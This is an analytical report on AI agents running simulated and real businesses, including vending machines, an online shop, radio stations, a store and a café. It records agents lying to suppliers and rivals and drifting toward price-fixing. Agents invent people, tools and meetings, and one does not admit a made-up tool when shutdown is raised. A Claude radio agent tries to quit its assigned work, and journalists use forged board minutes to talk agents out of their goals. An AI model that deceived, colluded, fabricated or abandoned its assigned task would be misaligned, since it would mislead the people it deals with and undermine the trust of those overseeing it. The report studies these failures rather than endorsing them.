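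Single lies are weaker evidence of this. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. The rule is sensible, but most of the lies it identifies don't require long memory. For example, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda and told a new supplier thirteen steps later that it was paying $1.00. It had asked for $1.00 and failed to get it, and the new supplier matched that price. On day 200 of another run, it multiplied the real prices by about 0.79 and passed off the results as a former distributor's price list. Both cases show intent and competent arithmetic, but neither required the agent to remember a lie for long.

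Longer schemes are more informative if we know what the agent remembered. Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it several simulated months later. The denial may have been a deliberate lie, but an agent that had lost the old e-mails to compaction could have sent it in good faith. Telling which requires knowing what its notes and reasoning contained at the time. The evidence is clearer for Grok 4.7, which recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments for its later steps to follow.

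In some runs, the agent kept pursuing profit but loosened the limits it had set itself. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. One reply to Soares was that an AI's wish to act with integrity could override its wish to finish a task. Opus 5.5 refused to collude thirty times, which supports this reply, but the Fable 5 and Opus 5 runs are evidence against relying on it.

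### The dispute over simulation awareness

One objection is that nobody was harmed and the models may have known it. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model, which was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance, worked out that it was in a simulation. Andon Labs describes Opus 4.8 as often aware of being in a simulation too. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. If a model treats the exercise as a game, a false quote to a supplier is like a bluff at poker and reveals little about how the model would treat a real wholesaler.

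Andon Labs, which Petersson runs, has answered that models often use awareness of the simulation as a rationalisation. On its account, models learn to misbehave when training rewards it but avoid describing themselves as bad, so they look for an excuse. Fable 5 gave this some support when it called price-fixing wrong even in a simulation in its reasoning. It also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to, which is odd if it regarded everything as a game. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it would do. Opus 4.8's behaviour is consistent with this, as it sometimes declined to collude because the simulation might punish it, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics.

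This reply shows that believing in a simulation doesn't fully excuse the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the same models would lie as much to real people. The instruction to maximise profit can't fully explain the lying either, since Astra reached a higher balance without lying. A useful next experiment would give the same agents the same business and forbid them to lie or collude. The Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI models treat other AIs they manage, hints at what that experiment might find. TechRepublic reports that a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

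The dispute matters less for coherence, because the belief was true. An agent that correctly infers it is in a simulation understands its situation better than one that reports a $2 fee to the FBI. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge quoted by Futurism, described earlier models as being in a "slightly dreamy, confused state" and often unaware that they were AIs.

### MerchantBench

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a test from outside Andon Labs, makes the 2026 models look less steady. It had agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days. The team, from Alibaba and three Chinese universities, built the simulation from the records of 98,843 real products on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace. The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders, the simulation immediately buys the item from a supplier with the shop's cash, and the customer's payment arrives some time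 after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews also come late, so the agent has to connect them with decisions it made long before.

The expected number of orders for a product in a given hour is

λ = *D* × *w* × *r* × *ℓ* × (*p* / *p*₀)^(−ε)

where *D* is the real product's demand that day, *w* spreads it over the hours, *r* reflects the shop's rating, *ℓ* depends on how long the shop has listed the product, *p*/*p*₀ compares its price with a reference price, and ε is the customers' sensitivity to price. The formula contains no term for how many other products the shop sells, which matters for one of the failures below.

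The agent can act twice each simulated day, for a total of 730 windows. Shi, Tao and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses, with three runs each. ReAct is a minimal loop, while Hermes adds planning, memory and code execution. The researchers scored the final net assets. They also measured persistence as the share of windows in which the agent used at least one tool, taking the lowest share in any 30-day period. Three people with no e-commerce experience and a simple rule-based program also ran the shop.

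| Operator | Final net assets (RMB) | Activity in the least active 30 days | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 100% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 22% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 66% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 99% | 7,257 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35,560 | 32% | 1,138 |
| Rule-based program | 24,480 | 100% | 3,236 |
| Kimi K2.6, Hermes | 23,960 | 18% | 969 |
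| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 6,560 | 31% | 660 |

The best combination of model and harness, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, made an average of 27.3% of what the people made, and 6 of the 16 combinations did worse than the program. Qwen3.7-Max's three Hermes runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55% of their mean, compared with 3.3% for Sol in the minimal harness.

Sol's steady runs are a reason not to read the 27.3% as a coherence score. Sol stayed active all year and made nearly as many tool calls as the people, but earned less than a fifth as much. Its profit margin was higher than theirs, but it had only about a tenth as many orders. Sol seems to have followed a poor strategy consistently. This report uses "coherence" more narrowly than Shi, Tao and colleagues, who count a failure to revise a poor policy as a loss of "strategic coherence".

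Other agents did become less active, and more quietly than in 2025. In the minimal harness, Qwen3.7-Max acted in 68% of its windows in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. Supplier checks rose from 14% to 34% of its tool calls, as it reacted to events and did less to find new products or change prices. In one Hermes run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop could not recover, then took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 windows, although it still had workable options.

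False beliefs lasted for months when they entered an agent's memory. In one Hermes run, Claude Opus 4.8 inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. The demand formula has no such effect, but the agent kept removing products, going from 47 on day 54 to three on day 322. A human shopkeeper might have made the same guess, since it would be plausible on a real website, but holding to it for most of a year as the shop emptied was a coherence breakdown.

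Qwen3.7-Max made a simpler mistake in another Hermes run. On day 282, with 83 days left, it misremembered the simulation as ending on day 285 and stopped filling vacant places in the shop. It corrected the error only after day 285 passed and the simulation continued.

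## Claude's shop in Anthropic's offices

The customers in these simulations were software. By the end of March 2025, Andon Labs had put nearly the same agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where the customers built language models and wanted to test this one's limits.

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes the first month or so. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Petersson told Latent Space that adapting the Vending-Bench code for the first version took about three days.

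The instructions told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They gave it a name, an e-mail address and a "home office". They also said that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee. Claudius could search the web, change prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, the office chat service. Its e-mail tool for writing to wholesalers sent no real e-mail, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling Claudius.

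Backlund and Petersson had expected Claudius to study sales figures and try out new snacks. They had not planned for customers to place orders, but people asked on Slack for strange items, and Claudius got them. Petersson had hoped it would act more like an entrepreneur, who hears a request and waits to see whether five other people want the same item.

### How the shop lost money

TIME reports that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month. The steepest drop came from metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and colleagues joined in. Claudius bought around 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss because it had quoted prices without any research.

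Memory was part of the problem. The shop's full history would not fit in the context window, so Claudius depended on its notes, and Anthropic calls learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this phase. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. Memory may also have contributed to the cube losses. Andon Labs later changed the stock records so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, which suggests that it sometimes couldn't before.

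Claudius also made poor decisions when it had the relevant facts. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

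Claudius also gave in to customers easily. It handed out discount codes to people who asked, let others use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that appeals to fairness often worked, such as asking why one colleague should get a discount and another shouldn't. Yet Claudius did refuse to sell methamphetamine or explain how to make harmful substances.

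The discounts are the hardest case to classify. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This could have been a memory failure, if the plan was no longer in its context window or notes. But Claudius may still have had the plan and failed to resist the next person who asked for a discount, in which case better notes would not have helped.

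A shopkeeper who never looks up the cost of tungsten is bad at the job. Adopting a policy on good grounds and dropping it the same week is the ordinary mistake that looks most like a coherence breakdown, because the shopkeeper is not keeping plans and actions consistent.

### The identity confusion of 31 March and 1 April

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius replied angrily and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

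The argument continued overnight. Claudius claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. Around then, it began writing as though it were human.

On the morning of 1 April, it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, in a blue blazer and a red tie. One message printed by TIME placed it at the vending machine at that moment and promised that it would stay until 10:30. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius became alarmed about its identity and tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security team. (Its e-mail tool sent no real e-mail, so presumably no guard ever read them.)

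Claudius later noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic security where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. No meeting took place, and nobody had modified it. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

So Claudius returned to normal behavior through a second false belief. It correctly concluded that it was not a person, but it based that conclusion on an invented story. In the Gemini 2.0 Flash run in Vending-Bench, by contrast, the agent recovered by rereading a real e-mail and noticing its date. Anyone judging Claudius by its sales alone would have recorded a complete recovery, but its notes contained a false account of what the security team had told it, which the agent could have taken as fact at a later step.

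The Vending-Bench agent that wrote to the FBI is a closer parallel. Both agents reported an imaginary problem to an authority that could not answer. The earlier agent kept escalating when no reply came, while Claudius invented a reply that happened to let it go back to work. If the invented reply had confirmed its fears, the episode might have gone on for days.

### What may have set it off

Anthropic says "we do not understand what exactly triggered the identity confusion", but notes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive and that Claudius had discovered some of this. For example, its instructions said that it was communicating by e-mail when it was really using Slack. An agent that finds one of its instructions to be false has some reason to doubt the others, including the one that called it a digital agent. This might explain why Claudius claimed to be wearing a blazer, but it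 doesn't explain why Claudius made up Sarah.

The instructions also described Claudius like a person, as an owner with a name and a home office. A model that has read a great deal about small-business owners might add other human details. But the same instructions identified it as a digital agent, and Claudius contradicted them even though the harness presumably showed them to the model at every step.

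The order of events suggests a simpler explanation. Claudius falsely claimed to have a contact at the firm. After a person challenged this, it elaborated, claiming a contract with the firm and then a body to sign it. A post on the blog AI Weirdness about a later version of this shop compares language models to improvising actors, who follow their instructions only while doing so is the most likely next line in the script. On this view, once the record contained an indignant businessman, the model kept writing that character. The cartoon address fits this explanation, since it must have come from fiction.

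These explanations are plausible but unproven. Anthropic connects the episode to the unpredictability of models in long contexts, but one episode isn't enough to tell whether length was the cause. Rerunning the model many times from the record as it stood on the afternoon of 31 March, with and without the misleading details, would at least show how often it claims to be a human shopkeeper.

### New tools and a lenient manager

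Anthropic published a second report titled *Project Vend* on 18 December 2025, covering what it calls phase two. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

Andon Labs gave the agent a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, reminders, and payment links so that it could collect money before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers directly, so a person checked every purchase. Backlund told Latent Space that a single agent had been jumping between about ten Slack threads at once, so the company also split it into parallel branches that each handled their own conversations and shared some memory.

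Anthropic also required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of any newly requested product before replying. Prices rose and waits lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the changes that helped most, and compares it to checklists that preserve what an organisation has learned. The comparison is close to literal for an agent with a limited context window, because the procedure made Claudius look up the facts for each request instead of relying on memory.

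Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set sales targets and stop the giveaways, but this worked less well. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But when Claudius asked permission to treat a customer leniently, Seymour approved about eight times as often as it refused. It refused more than 100 requests, which implies more than 800 approvals. Seymour also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely, so some of the generosity had only moved from discounts to refunds and credits. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

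Backlund described how Seymour became less strict. Seymour would first insist on margins, Claudius would explain that the customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents held the same view. Anthropic points out that both ran on the same underlying model, so the manager had most of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct.

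### Conversations that ran all night

The founders sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Seymour had been writing to each other all night. In the exchange Anthropic published, Seymour announces "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and Claudius confirms it as the absolute pinnacle of achievement. The two agents were celebrating 12 hours and 47 minutes of work, which had supposedly produced $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", though by December the shops were on two continents. Claudius also counted 27 notes recording the journey, so some of this had been saved.

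This combines a loop with a derailment. Both agents still remembered that they ran a business, and their messages are full of revenue figures and completion metrics, but they had stopped doing anything those figures could measure. Petersson guesses that when two agents talk for hours with no outsider present, their own text fills their context windows and they drift towards being the helpful assistants they were trained to be, agreeing with each other. Other researchers have seen Claude models behave this way in conversation with copies of themselves.

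The same escalation could turn to despair. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) prints the reasoning of a chief-executive agent on Sonnet 4 during what Andon Labs calls a perceived crisis. Customers were asking for refunds, and the Andon Labs staff who processed them by hand had not answered for a little over half an hour. The agent declared a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and filled its records with practically meaningless notes and tasks in the same style. Andon Labs says that in extreme cases agents felt such urgency that they stopped using their tools efficiently. Andon Labs mentions only one deployment with a chief executive. This agent was therefore probably Seymour, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent evidence.

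Anthropic eventually reduced the all-night conversations with more forceful instructions. This suggests they were a fairly shallow kind of breakdown, though a person had to notice them first.

### Why the shop began to make money

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's chart of weekly results shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. The cause of the improvement is much less clear than the chart makes it seem.

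Anthropic credits the required procedures, the research tools and better prompts. It also credits Clothius, a separate agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. By The Decoder's reading, branded stress balls earned a margin of over 40%, while hats lost 50%. Even some tungsten cubes became profitable, which Anthropic says was mainly because Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them in-house.

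The model changed as well. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, shortly before the steady profits began, so the same chart could support the view that models matter most. Anthropic says it also helped that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The shop may have stopped giving away its stock because Claudius got better at running it or because customers pushed less for discounts.

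Anthropic acknowledges that there is no clear division between the two phases, because Andon Labs kept changing the design throughout. Separating the causes would have required testing the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones, with equally determined customers. Without those tests, the profits are evidence that this combination of model, tools, human help and weary customers could run a small shop, but little evidence of how much more coherent the model had become.

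Some of phase two's failures were still odd. During a vote on the new manager's name, an employee persuaded Claudius that the contest was to choose the actual chief executive, and Claudius announced that the employee had won. Petersson remembers the employee resigning the next day, while Anthropic says that the project's overseers had to take control back. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Both agents also agreed to lock in a price for onions to be delivered in January, until someone told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. The mistake was forgivable, and they cancelled the plan as soon as they heard, as coherent agents should when they get new evidence.

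### Seven machines in August 2025

Andon Labs' safety report covers seven machines that six models ran in the offices of AI and related companies. Together the machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people. None had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in.

The most expensive idea was a "Happy Hour" in which an agent running on Sonnet 4 sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1. When one customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. A customer had earlier asked the agent to include scores for trust and business in every message, and Andon Labs thought the agent was working much harder to raise those scores than its profits.

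When someone asked the agent whether the promotion was financially viable, it worked out that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 against revenue of $40. It wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether its plan was feasible helped correct its behavior. Such agents evidently still had access to the goal but gave it too little weight against a constant flow of requests.

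In Vending-Bench, the harness also reminded agents to continue their mission, but stuck agents ignored the reminder hundreds of times. A person's question about the cost of a Cybertruck may have worked better because it pointed to a specific mistake, which the fixed reminder did not. The models also differed, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

Agents also invented things. One running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. When Backlund questioned it, it described the tool in increasing detail, including a name and a list of inputs. When he raised the possibility of shutting it down, it offered to stop using the tool but never admitted that the tool didn't exist. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b made up a four-person pricing team. In its reasoning, the model noted that it had no names to give, then chose some. Andon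 Labs says agents also gave out false information because the truth had left their context window or they had forgotten to check, and usually apologised when corrected, but neither cause explains the pricing team.

Human checks prevented some of the damage. People created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person had to approve the purchase. The Slack connection showed the agent only users' names, so it could hardly have told the impostor from the employee. Because this was a flaw in the harness, even a coherent agent might have been deceived.

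### The Wall Street Journal trial

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic extended the experiment to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, which hosted a machine for three weeks. Joanna Stern described the results in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Stern stocked the shelves and logged what was on them, because the cabinet had no sensors.

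The first version used Sonnet 3.7 and kept to its rules while only a few people were talking to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another colleague cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, and all prices went to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. A PlayStation costs far more than the $80 limit, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit no longer applied. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

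After a week, Anthropic installed the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. This version ended the free promotion and refused price cuts for a while. Long then produced a forged document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation devoted to fun, along with minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Seymour discussed this with Claudius and accepted it, and everything became free again.

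Long's forged minutes gave Claudius false evidence, and an agent that obeys what appears to be its board is gullible but not necessarily incoherent. Long's Soviet story offered no real evidence, yet Claudius gave up its goal after enough repetition. That failure is much closer to the breakdowns in the simulations.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that a full context window may have made Claudius lose track of its goals and limits. The contrast between the quiet first days and the crowded channel fits that explanation. But 70 people also make many more attempts than a handful do, and one successful attempt is enough to set every price to zero. The trial also doesn't show how much phase two's changes achieved, because the second version had both a different model and different management, and it faced journalists who had already had a week's practice. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic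 team responsible, said that earlier models would have done far worse and that this one had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic's ordinary users get.

### Was helpfulness to blame?

Anthropic suspects that many of the models' problems came from training them to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the mistakes should favour whoever is talking to the agent, and most of the expensive ones did. The discounts, the free cubes, the Happy Hour credits and Seymour's 800 approvals all gave people what they asked for. Andon Labs says that in practically every case of apparent deception it found, the agent had made something up to please a customer.

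Claude's errors favored customers for months, whereas random errors would sometimes have overcharged them. This looks more like the steady pursuit of customers' approval over the profit Claude was assigned to make. It mildly supports Soares's claim that a system may end up pursuing something its makers did not ask for.

Training for helpfulness explains the failures of resistance well, but only some of the failures of judgement and hardly any of the failures of memory. When someone offered $100 for Irn-Bru, the most helpful response would have been to order it. Inventing a payment account helped nobody, and neither did threatening to replace the people who restocked the shop. Vending-Bench agents also broke down, although they had no customers to please.

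AI Weirdness offers a competing explanation for the newsroom's successes, which is that models are improvisers. On this account, customers can talk an agent into any scenario they make likely enough, and the results were generous only because the customers wanted free things. One way to test this would be to see whether people can persuade the agent to overcharge them just as easily. Nobody seems to have tried that in an exchange as long as 140 messages.

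Later Claude models are the best evidence that the generosity came from training and could change. Futurism and others reported that in simulations, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices, misled its rivals, and promised a customer a refund that it decided not to pay. Petersson connects the move away from assistant-like behaviour with newer reinforcement learning methods, which reward models for their results. But the simulations are not fully comparable to the real shops, because the customers were simulated and the agents had stronger instructions to maximise their balance. Backlund told Latent Space that in the real shops, Claudius had become better at not quoting prices that were too low, and so needed less supervision from Seymour.

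Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Petersson as doubting that people could run the original machine much better than the agent did, a strong claim from the head of the company that built it. Andon Labs had also let about 25 Fortune journalists interact freely with another agent, Vendo, whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. That trial, reported in June 2026, suggests that agents can become better at resisting manipulation while their memory remains unreliable. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery, the kind of trick that had worked on Seymour. But under dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

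## Radio stations and shops run by models for months

After the office shop, Andon Labs gave models businesses that were open to the public. Four of them were internet radio stations, run by Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. When Andon Labs published its results in May 2026, the stations had been on air for about five months, according to a Business Insider article excerpted in The SWLing Post (2026), a blog for radio listeners. The Decoder's headline, *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, gives a slightly longer period.

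Each agent started with $20 and the same prompt. It chose the songs, planned the programmes, dealt with listeners, managed its money and had to find sponsors. Andon Labs replaced some of the models during the experiment, so one station's history can cover two quite different agents.

### What the stations broadcast

Gemini's station began best. Andon Labs found the presenter warm and natural, but after 96 hours it began to pair historical disasters with ironic songs. It matched the Bhola cyclone, which killed 500,000 people, with Pitbull's "Timber", because the song is about things going down. Its broadcasts later filled with corporate jargon. The agent went from using the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" 80 times a day to 229, and for 84 days in a row the phrase appeared in 99% of broadcasts. Every segment followed one template, and the time of day determined which of eight programme names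 it used. The Decoder attributes all this to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google released that model only in February 2026, so an earlier Gemini must have been on air in the first week, and perhaps for some of the jargon too.

Claude's station ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, until Opus 4.7 replaced it in April. Haiku fixated on a shooting in Minneapolis by ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. It named the victim on air, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. It also discussed unions, strikes and work-life balance, began to question its own working conditions and tried to quit. In a long broadcast on 4 March, it complained of a system "designed to keep me performing" and directed listeners to real immigrants' rights groups. Opus 4.7 has apparently been more stable.

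As a radio presenter, Grok could not separate its reasoning from its script. It broadcast fragments of LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". Later it gave the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days, or about 40,000 times. Andon Labs switched the station to Grok 4.3 in May, so an earlier version produced the weather loop. Only about 3% of the new model's 5,404 messages contained any speech, though Andon Labs thought those sounded more human than ever. At some point Grok also claimed sponsorship deals with "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors" that did not exist.

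GPT's station kept going, with slow prose that read more like short stories than radio, and it named producers and release years. It mentioned real political entities an average of 1.3 times a day and never more than 11, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. Only Gemini's station closed a sponsorship deal, selling a month of advertisements to a start-up for $45.

Andon Labs measured variety with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. GPT scored 35%, well above the others. Loops make the ratio very low. For example, a weather report of 20 different words read 480 times in a day scores 20/9,600, or about 0.2%. But the ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so only samples of similar length can be compared fairly. The share of messages containing speech is harder to interpret,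 because a presenter that lets the music play may be doing its job, and whether 3% means near silence depends on how often the harness called the model.

### How a presenter can reinforce its own catchphrase

A presenter that sees its own recent broadcasts will tend to sound like them, much as the agent that wrote to the FBI kept adding to a history full of emergency notices. Suppose that a share *s* of the broadcasts in the context window contain a certain phrase, and that the chance of the next one containing it is f(*s*). Whenever f(*s*) is greater than *s*, the new broadcast is more likely to contain the phrase than the old one it pushes out, and the share tends to rise. It settles where f(*s*) = *s*, which could be at 99%. Truncation is no help by then, because the text leaving the window and the text replacing it both contain the phrase. (This is an illustration of the mechanism, not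 something Andon Labs fitted to its data.)

Gemini's figures fit the feedback explanation but don't establish it. A rigid schedule, a lack of outside events, or a catchphrase saved in the agent's notes could also produce repetitive radio. If feedback contributed, it wasn't enough on its own, since GPT had the same starting conditions and stayed varied. Gemini's catchphrase and Grok's weather message both lasted 84 days, which may be chance, but Andon Labs could also have started or ended both loops by changing both stations at once. Testing whether feedback caused the repetition would require running the same model with its old broadcasts hidden. Laboratory experiments on self-conditioning, the effect of a model's earlier output on its later output, come closer to doing this.

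Andon Labs blames the poor business results partly on an overly simple harness. It has since moved the stations to the harness that runs its store and café.

### Was Claude's attempt to quit a breakdown?

Haiku 4.5's stated reason for quitting, according to Business Insider, was that broadcasting around the clock was unethical. That reason fits its interest in unions and working hours, and resigning on principle would not make a human presenter incoherent. Haiku 4.5 also objected openly, on air, which is better than quietly sabotaging the station.

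But the agent's stance seems to have depended heavily on what was in the news. Andon Labs calls the fixation on the shooting "probably arbitrary" and thinks a different news cycle would have radicalised the agent around another cause. The agent also went through a spiritual phase, which is hard to reconcile with a settled position on labour rights. When Andon Labs set up automated messages of encouragement, the agent treated them as coming from an authority and grew defiant. Stuck agents in Vending-Bench had also responded to automatic reminders with increasingly elaborate refusals.

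This was a breakdown relative to the assigned goal. Goal drift describes it better than derailment because the agent moved from music to politics to its own conditions over weeks. The task may also have conflicted with something the model already valued, which would be easy to test. An experimenter could ask fresh copies of Haiku 4.5 to run a 24-hour station, then make the same request to copies that had first read weeks of the station's output. If the fresh copies also objected, the refusal would look like a stable preference.

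The episode resembles the case that worries Soares, in which an agent keeps pursuing a goal nobody assigned and treats redirection as an obstacle. The example is mild because the agent mostly made speeches, and the trouble apparently subsided when Andon Labs changed the model.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a store, Andon Market, in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to turn a profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was running on Claude Fable 5 by July.

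Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It interviewed about 20 job applicants by video call with its camera off, and rejected computer science and physics students because they lacked retail experience. Andon Labs formally employs all the workers on guaranteed pay, and its staff can step in when a monitoring system reports that Luna has broken a rule. Clerks do the physical work, and one told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist.

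The store has lost money throughout. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, put the early loss at about $13,000 and gave Luna's estimate that it needed about $500 a day to break even. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. By mid-September, about $60,000 of the budget remained. Revenue had reached roughly $20,000, and the AI itself had cost about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). That revenue averages around $120 a day, about a quarter of Luna's break-even estimate.

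The store's real loss is probably larger than the $40,000 drop. It took in $20,000, so it can have spent only about $60,000 from its budget. Five months' rent and the AI bill come to $57,500, which would leave $2,500 for wages, stock and decoration. Some of these costs must have been paid from other funds.

Some of Luna's mistakes were ordinary retail errors. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Others look more like memory problems. Luna kept mistaking a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it. Poor perception explains the first request, but a note about the cover would have prevented the later ones.

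Luna wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training but went no further, as *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports. The policy was still in its notes, but Luna did not look it up, much as an agent in some Vending-Bench runs never reread its e-mail. The recovery depended on someone at Andon Labs knowing to ask Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

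Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. In July, with Fable 5 in charge, an employee opened the store 91 minutes late, and Luna logged this as "no issue". Etailment counts 27 late arrivals without a warning and reports that Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. Even if Luna had remembered the policy, it might have been too agreeable to apply it, as Claudius was with its discounts.

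### Andon Café

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini. Mona secured permits, arranged utilities, wrote the menu, chose suppliers and, after telephone interviews, hired baristas, who made the coffee.

Mona ordered badly from the start. It bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on both orders and on the "Hall of Shame" shelf where the baristas displayed such purchases. PC Gamer reports that Mona sometimes ordered far too much bread and sometimes none, and on days when it ordered none, the café had no sandwiches. The bread orders come closer to a coherence breakdown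 than the egg order, which was a lapse in judgement, because Mona had contracts with bakeries and could order through them.

The café served 50 to 80 customers a day in its first week, according to an AFP report carried by Newsbeast, *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. It took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but PBS reported that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, most of which had gone on setup. By November, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. Novelty and press attention must explain some of the early trade, but they don't fully explain such a large fall.

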